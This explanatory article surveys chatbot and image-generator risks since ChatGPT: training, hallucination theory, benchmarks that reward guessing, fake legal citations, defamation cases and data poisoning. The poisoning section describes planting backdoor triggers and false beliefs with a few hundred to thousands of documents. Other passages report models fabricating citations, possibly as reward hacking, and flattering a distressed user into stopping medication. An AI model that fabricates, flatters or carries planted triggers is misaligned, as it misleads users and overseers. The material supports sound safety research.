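# Safety risks of internet-trained chatbots and image generators since ChatGPT

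## How these systems work and what changed in late 2022

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and its main rivals, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM predicts text using a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produce pictures from a written description. Developers train both kinds of system largely on material scraped from the web, and both reached the general public in 2022. The safety problems since then include invented facts, bad medical advice, flattery of distressed users, fake sexual images of real people and cheaper fraud. Most of these problems arise from a particular step in building or using the systems.

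### From a question to an answer

Someone might ask a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" A wrong answer could harm them, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it.

Pretraining takes place months before a chatbot answers a user's question. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from public web pages, and the model learns patterns in that text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's numbers (its parameters) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training reduces the average penalty, which for each token is −log p(next token | all the tokens before it). The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct token a probability of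 0.9, and about 1.4 if it gave it a probability of 0.25.

The scraped pages on ibuprofen include drug leaflets, forum threads and advertisements for supplements. Developers filter out some of the worst text and give more weight to some sources. After that, training penalizes a wrong word prediction in the same way whether the text is a leaflet or an advertisement. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, which is one reason models state falsehoods so fluently.

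Two developments made this simple exercise work as well as it does, as Wang and Kantarcioglu explain in *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a review of the risks to individual users. The first was the transformer, a network design that made much larger models practical to train by processing the words of a passage in parallel instead of one after another. The second was the finding that performance keeps improving as the model, the training text and the computing power all grow.

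A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. Given the ibuprofen question, it may well add four more questions about painkillers, because such questions often appear in lists on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer. The developer usually starts with example conversations for the model to imitate, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the preference model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then trains the LLM to produce answers with higher scores.

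The assistant's polite tone, its habit of recommending a pharmacist and its refusal of some requests all come from this stage. Part of its tendency to flatter does too, since people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. In the past two years developers have also relied heavily on rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, though advice about tablets is much harder to check that way.

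The model receives a system prompt before the user's question. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which may set the chatbot's name and tone and the subjects it should avoid. Users normally cannot see these instructions. An operator can rewrite them in minutes, without retraining the model, and so change the chatbot's behaviour in every conversation at once.

The chatbot may also use retrieval, in which it sends a query to a search engine and the software around the model copies passages from the resulting pages into the model's input. Pretraining covers nothing after a certain date, so a chatbot needs retrieval to mention last week's drug recall. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a study of which AI risks get attention, describes retrieval as the main remedy that developers have applied to invented facts. But the answer then depends on which pages the search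 finds.

The model writes its reply one token at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it has computed, until it produces a special token that marks the end. Two people who ask about ibuprofen in identical words can therefore get different answers, and one of them may be wrong. A screenshot of a bad answer shows that the failure can happen, but a researcher has to ask the same question many times to learn how often it does.

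### From a description to a picture

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models. Their training material consists of pictures from the web together with nearby text, often the short description that a site's author wrote for blind readers or for search engines. During training the developer's software takes a picture x₀ and mixes random noise ε into it, in an amount that depends on a step number t:

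xₜ = √(āₜ) · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

Here āₜ falls from nearly 1 (the picture is almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. The penalty is the squared difference between its estimate and the noise the software added.

Generation reverses this process. Given a description such as "a mayor cutting a ribbon outside a new library", a text encoder turns the words into numbers, and the generator starts from random noise. At each step, the network uses the encoded words to estimate what part of the image is noise, and the software removes some of it. After a few dozen steps, a picture remains. To make the picture follow the description more closely, the software usually computes two estimates, one with the words and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them.

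The procedure works equally well whether or not the mayor exists or ever cut the ribbon. If the training pictures include many photographs of a real mayor with the name in the caption, the name alone can be enough to produce a likeness. Some newer generators work differently. The one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025 predicts an image piece by piece, much as an LLM predicts text, but it also learned from captioned pictures.

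### Warnings before ChatGPT

Researchers had anticipated many of these risks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a one-sentence prompt into a passable news story, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, the last in November 2019, and reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then. The release was a limited test of the risk, however, because few people outside the field knew how to run such a model.

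Two papers in 2021 raised further concerns about language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that text from the web over-represents some people's views, and that readers find meaning in fluent output where there is none. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind sorted the risks into six areas, which Chalkidis and Søgaard list as discrimination and hate speech, information hazards (such as leaks of private data), misinformation, malicious use, harms from how people interact with the models, and environmental and economic damage. Nearly all the problems with public chatbots fit into one of these six areas. A later taxonomy has seven areas and adds risks such as loss of control over very capable systems.

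In mid-November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Users soon posted examples of false but authoritative-sounding scientific text, and Meta took the demo down within three days. About two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and kept it online, although it also invented facts and references.

### What public release added

The main changes with ChatGPT were that anybody could type a question into a free web page, and that so many people did. Little of the underlying technology was new. OpenAI had been selling access to a similar model since 2020, and the image generator Stable Diffusion had been free to download since August 2022.

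OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and said in July that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion a week. These are the company's own figures, and they are not exact counts of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. According to the footnote, the company counted logged-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. Nobody outside the company can say how large the excess is or whether OpenAI still counts this way.

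Surveys avoid that problem. In a June 2026 poll by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults said they use chatbots. In August 2024, only 33% said they had ever used one. The wording of the question changed in between, but the real growth is probably larger than 18 points, because the older question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up.

A chatbot also gives one confident answer instead of a page of links. Someone who puts the ibuprofen question to a traditional search engine sees a hospital, a newspaper and a shop side by side and can judge between them. Even when a chatbot cites its sources, the reader has to make an effort to look at them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey by the Oxford institute, found that 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories always or often click through from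 a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because it includes people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of the sample does, so somewhat under half of those users say they always or often click through. People also tend to overstate such habits.

Conversations with a chatbot are private. Outsiders can find a newspaper error or a false social media post, count it and ask for a correction, but only the user and the company can see what a chatbot told someone about their medication. Researchers have to rely on test questions they write themselves, conversations that users hand over, surveys, and whatever the companies publish. Each of these sources is incomplete, and test questions tend to be tidier than the ones real people ask.

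Text and pictures also became almost free to produce. A few hundred words from one of the cheaper models cost a fraction of a cent, and most people pay nothing because they can use free accounts. The low price helps students and swindlers alike, including a swindler who needs a thousand different letters.

Developers discover many failures only after release. They test a model beforehand, but no test comes close to covering the variety of prompts the public will type. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts the number of messages about health care alone at billions a week. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one message in a million happens thousands of times a week, yet a test of 100,000 prompts would most likely miss it.

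### What people ask about

Health is one of the most common serious uses of chatbots. In the same June survey, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, found 32% for the past year, so the figure of about a third seems reliable. Worldwide, OpenAI says that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about health care in a given week, and over 40 million do so every day.

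Kikuchi and colleagues report that 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. This measures satisfaction rather than accuracy, since people who could spot a wrong answer about drug interactions would have had less need to ask. In an earlier survey cited by Wang and Kantarcioglu, 10% of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them. Nobody checked those reports, and the harms may range from wasted time to something much worse.

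News is still a minor use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of its respondents get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year before. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, so a chatbot's errors can mislead them about sources as well as the news itself.

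### Three routes to harm

The ibuprofen question can go wrong through model error, when the model's answer describes the combination as safe but it is unsafe for this user. Invented court cases, outdated election dates, private details leaked from the training data and repeated stereotypes are failures of the same sort. Nobody intends the harm, and the remedy is a more accurate or more careful model.

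A model can also do harm by influencing its user, even if each sentence it writes is true. For example, a user might say they are tired of taking their tablets, and the chatbot might warmly agree, message after message, until the user stops taking them. Persuasion carries a similar risk, since a chatbot that can talk one person out of a conspiracy theory could also talk someone into one. Checking single answers for accuracy will not catch such cases, because the harm builds up over a conversation.

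A person can also use the model against others, for instance by generating hundreds of fake testimonials for a worthless blood pressure cure. The victims may never have used a chatbot. Because the model is doing what its user wants, making it more accurate and helpful increases the harm. The defence has to come from refusals, filters, the law, or the platforms where the material is posted.

The routes can combine when one person's misuse leads to a model's error for someone else. For example, the seller of the worthless cure might publish the testimonials on the web, and a chatbot might later retrieve them to answer another user's question.

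Developers and researchers have not paid equal attention to all three routes. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025 for keywords. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, factual accuracy was a common concern, and cyberattacks and weapons became more prominent in the last two years. Dependence on chatbots and its effects on mental health and thinking, which are part of the second route, received little attention. Among about 18,000 papers at the main AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on these subjects. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms in their titles or abstracts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

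## Why chatbots invent facts

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations repeat errors from web pages, but many have no source, as when the model makes up a birthday, a book or a court case. The best-known explanation comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some invention close to unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove it because the most influential tests reward guessing.

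In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three later chatbots what the obscure abbreviation "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know.

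### Writing and judging

The theory starts with judging whether individual statements are valid, which is easier than writing. Half of the statements come from training text that is assumed to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from all plausible false statements.

Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every text. Statements above a certain probability count as valid and the rest count as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

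err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, and E is the set of plausible statements that are errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err is the probability that a statement the model generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly in the half-and-half test, if it accepts everything to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|.
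- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above that cut-off and the total probability they have in the training distribution.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each false statement above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the judge's error rate, because false statements make up half the test and are all equally likely. It adds more than 1/|E| to the writer's error rate, because the model generates it that often. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the writer's error rate as to the judge's.

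The other mistake is to reject a valid statement that falls below the cut-off. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text. A well-calibrated model then gives about 30% of its total probability to everything below the cut-off. Each valid statement there has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, which is small. The rest of the 30% must go to false statements.

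One example is a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. Ignoring leap years, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. "I don't know" is also a valid reply, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If text about birthdays normally states a date, a model with no information about this person does best by giving every date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so using the model's probabilities to judge dates means rejecting all of them, including the right one. Those judgments are therefore wrong on half the test (err_iiv = 0.5), and δ is zero because nothing is above the cut-off. The bound is 1 − 0.005, an error rate of at least 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

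The model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its probabilities would no longer match the text it learned from. δ would rise to 1, and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. Pretraining tends to reduce δ, because when a model gives the statements above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability up or down lowers the training penalty. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

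### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from millions of examples. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and while Albert Einstein's is all over the web, another person's may appear only in a single obituary.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor on errors from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

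err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the middle two terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18%.

The errors fall on birthdays missing from the model's training data, since the model may have memorized those that appeared once. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of items that turn up only once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. A biologist who has caught many species of butterfly only once can expect to find more unfamiliar species tomorrow. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, users will ask about many that are missing from it.

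The proofs assume error-free training text, a single way of writing each fact, and users who ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The proofs also assume that facts have no pattern. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same problem, describes the equivalent condition in an earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala: outside the training text, the model has no reliable signal that separates true statements from false ones. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model can often infer a person's nationality from their surname, or the subject of a thesis from the author's later work, so the floor on errors is likely to be too high for such facts.

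The floor also doesn't explain why models have often made up references, one of the most notorious kinds of invention. Academics and publishers mention a book or article in many places, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a second cause, that a neural network stores titles less well than an ordinary database. A similar weakness affects spelling puzzles. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It received the word as a few multi-letter tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

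### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining, so it does not rule out a chatbot that never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

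*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. This seems to contradict the previous proof, but the two use different definitions of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, including "I don't know" when an answer exists. Their result limits which questions a model can answer correctly, but leaves open whether it can avoid confident falsehoods.

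Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object to this whole approach in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that hallucination comes from the transformer design itself. A transformer has to produce some continuation of the text, and in their view it has no internal sign that it has run out of facts, so no change in rewards could teach it when to abstain. As evidence they cite their own "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the ones that fail. It prevented every false answer in their tests. That result shows that a good reference database helps, which Kalai and colleagues would accept, but it does not show that models lack any internal signal of ignorance.

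Direct measurements suggest that language models have an internal signal of whether a question is answerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Before a model had written a word, the study compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the lean towards answering was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

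Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to about 5% of the models' components. Some of these push towards an answer in the earlier layers, and others push towards abstention later, often too weakly to change the outcome. A small add-on program that read these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often. So the central claim of Ackermann and Emanuilov looks wrong, at least for these models, although the signal is far from perfect.

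A more modest objection holds up better. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstention helps but points out that the user still gets no answer, because the model's knowledge of the world is incomplete. Retrieval can fill some of the gaps, but a model may still misread the page it finds or fail to resolve a conflict between two pages.

### Why later training keeps the guesses

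Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on well-known benchmarks, and most of these give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of getting a date right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know".

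Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The grading guide for the tenth, WildBench, could give an honest "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer with factual errors.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams. The instructions set a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability q can then expect a score of

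q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

from an answer, which is above zero only if q is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and it pays to answer when the chance of being right is better than even. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points and the model should be more than 90% sure.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (wrong answer costs 1) | t = 0.9 (wrong answer costs 9) |
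|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The ranking of two of OpenAI's smaller models depends on the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that its lower accuracy had not come from knowing less.

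In the same study, researchers tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy dropped for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including zero.

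The models were also overconfident. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it is harder to establish whether such rewards cause models to invent facts. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the idea on open-weight models at different stages of training, using 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine. Naboulsi published the predictions and methods before running the tests. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so the extra length does not explain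 the result.

Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply citations on request and have more chances to invent them. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

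### How often current models guess wrong

Some newer benchmarks do penalize wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one that they built at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources. The models cannot search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each reply as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and three measures follow from the counts:

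accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, the same penalty as at t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered falsely, out of all those it did not get right, including those where it abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

In the current standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting ranks first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions falsely, which is roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%.

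The rankings differ because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, but it needs many correct answers to get a high net score. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Fable 5.2's rate of 57% does not mean that more than half its answers are false, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly. Few questions remain, and they are presumably the hardest ones.

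Gemini 4 Carbon is still the more cautious model. It must have been wrong on at most about 4% of all the questions, a third of Fable's figure. Its accuracy must also be at most about two thirds, because otherwise its net score would have been among the top three. Which model is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With a penalty of 9 points per mistake, Fable would score about −29 per hundred questions, worse than if it had answered none of them, though it might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated that penalty.

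Models have improved since November 2025, when Jackson and colleagues published the first results. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score then, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but false answers pulled their net scores below Claude's.

The questions changed between the two scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 is not an exact measure of progress. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on it as a result. Claude Opus 4.1 might well score below 4.8 on the new set, which would make the real improvement larger. Models could have trained on the questions that are public, but this does not seem to explain the rise, because across 86 models the scores on public and private questions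 differ by only 0.2 points on average.

The benchmark is also a limited guide to everyday use because its questions are much harder than most that people ask, and many chatbots can search the web before they answer. But search does not remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when a model finds nothing useful.

### Invented court cases

Courts have some of the best records of the consequences, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a filing cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in New York fined them $5,000 in June 2023.

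Language models can easily fabricate legal citations. Citations follow a regular format of two names, a volume, a page and a year, and the training data contains huge numbers of examples. But the specific combination of names and numbers is nearly arbitrary, like a person's birthday, so a model that has learned the format can still get the details wrong and produce a citation that looks right to anyone who doesn't check it.

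The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions in which a court dealt with material invented by AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases around May 2025. By the end of that year the list had 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gives 1,545 for early June 2026. The company Vaquill checked the site on 12 October 2026 and found 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States.

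Based on these counts, the list has grown by about five cases a day in 2026, roughly twice the pace of the second half of 2025. The pace has held steady during the year even though chatbot use has kept rising. Better models and more careful lawyers may each be part of the reason.

The list cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many court documents people write with a chatbot, and fake citations that no one notices are never added. The list also includes both professionals and people who represent themselves in court. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, left out people who represent themselves when it analysed American lawyers, and noted that its sample was out of date almost immediately.

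Specialist legal tools that search a database of real cases have not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. The products have changed since then, so these figures may be too high for current versions, but the library also cites a federal appeals case from 2026 as a newer example. The search tool can retrieve the wrong case, or the model can misdescribe the right one. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the second kind of error.

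### False accusations

An invented fact can damage a real person's reputation. In 2023 the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false description of a real lawsuit. In that description, Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group, but the actual lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

A state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. The judge found that the journalist had seen warnings about ChatGPT's errors and had soon established that the claim was false, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken it as fact. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no loss for which the court could award damages. Walters would have had a stronger case if a user had believed the claim and passed it on. The ruling does not bind courts in other states.

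Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, got further with a claim against Meta. He sued in April 2025, saying that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and that the company had failed to stop it after a complaint. The two sides settled that August, before any court decided whether Meta was liable, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

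Lawsuits probably cover a small share of the false accusations that chatbots make, because the person accused is seldom the one who asked the question and may never learn of the accusation.

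## How falsehoods on the web reach chatbot answers

Some false chatbot answers repeat a falsehood that someone put on a web page, whereas invented birthdays and court cases usually have no source. The developer may have included the page in the training text months or years earlier, or the chatbot's search may find it when the user asks. A search engine can stop showing a bad page within hours, but a developer has to train the model further to correct something it has already learned.

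### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, because it had learned its training text well. GPT-3 also got 1,241 × 123 wrong, but that was an ordinary mistake that it made because it had not learned multiplication well enough.

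Their test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people would answer each question wrongly. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully. The human score was 94%, but it came from one person who answered 250 of the questions and could use the web. "No comment" counted as truthful, which raised the scores of models that avoided answering. The best model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

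Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues had drafted many of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it reliably got right, which biased the test against that model. But a second family of models, not used in the selection, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, so the trend isn't explained by small models giving evasive answers.

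The trend did not last. Lin and colleagues expected further training to help more than extra size, and models released soon afterwards scored higher, though still well below the person. Some of these models had learned from human feedback, and one could browse the web. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also showed a gain from further training. After pretraining alone, GPT-4 scored only slightly higher on this test than the model behind the first ChatGPT, and RLHF then raised its score a great deal.

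A high score on TruthfulQA now means little, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021 and are probably in the training text. Recent claims make a better test. In July 2026, six popular chatbots with web access corrected about three quarters of the recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

### How much planted text it takes

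The superstition about mirrors is all over the web by accident. Someone could plant false or harmful text there on purpose, which is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and so would need far more text to attack a large model than a small one.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 harmful documents were enough to poison models of all four sizes they tested, while 100 did not work reliably. Working with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained the models from scratch with different numbers of harmful documents mixed into the training text. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and over 20 times as much training text as the smallest. Anthropic puts the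 poisoned share of the largest model's training text at 0.00016%.

These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, not to believe anything false. The phrase was rare, so the rest of the training text presumably contained little to counteract this. Many accurate pages contradict a false claim about a drug, and experiments on false beliefs have generally needed more text.

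In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to make a model treat a false fact as true, and implausible facts took more. Repeating a small set of documents many times worked well for plausible facts. For one implausible fact, however, a measure of belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a partial effect with fewer documents. A model with 8 billion parameters showed belief in false facts 8% of the time after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Both studies further trained existing models, so the false text came last and was concentrated. The same documents might have less effect if they were scattered through a full pretraining run.

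Medicine is a worrying target because readers may act on a wrong answer. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a small amount of false medical information to a popular training dataset made the resulting models more harmful. Amplyfi (2025), a market intelligence company, gives the amount as 0.001% of the training data, about six times the share in Anthropic's largest model. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer checking only those scores would have missed the damage. Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's statements against a database of established medical relationships.

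An attacker outside the laboratory has to get the pages past a developer's filters and into its dataset, and the effect then has to survive post-training. Anthropic considers access to the dataset a bigger obstacle than the number of documents.

### A disease invented in Gothenburg

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how a loose mention on the web could end up as fact in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. They published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before other scientists have reviewed them.

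Anyone who read the papers could tell they were fake. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and reports a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from one to six. It thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

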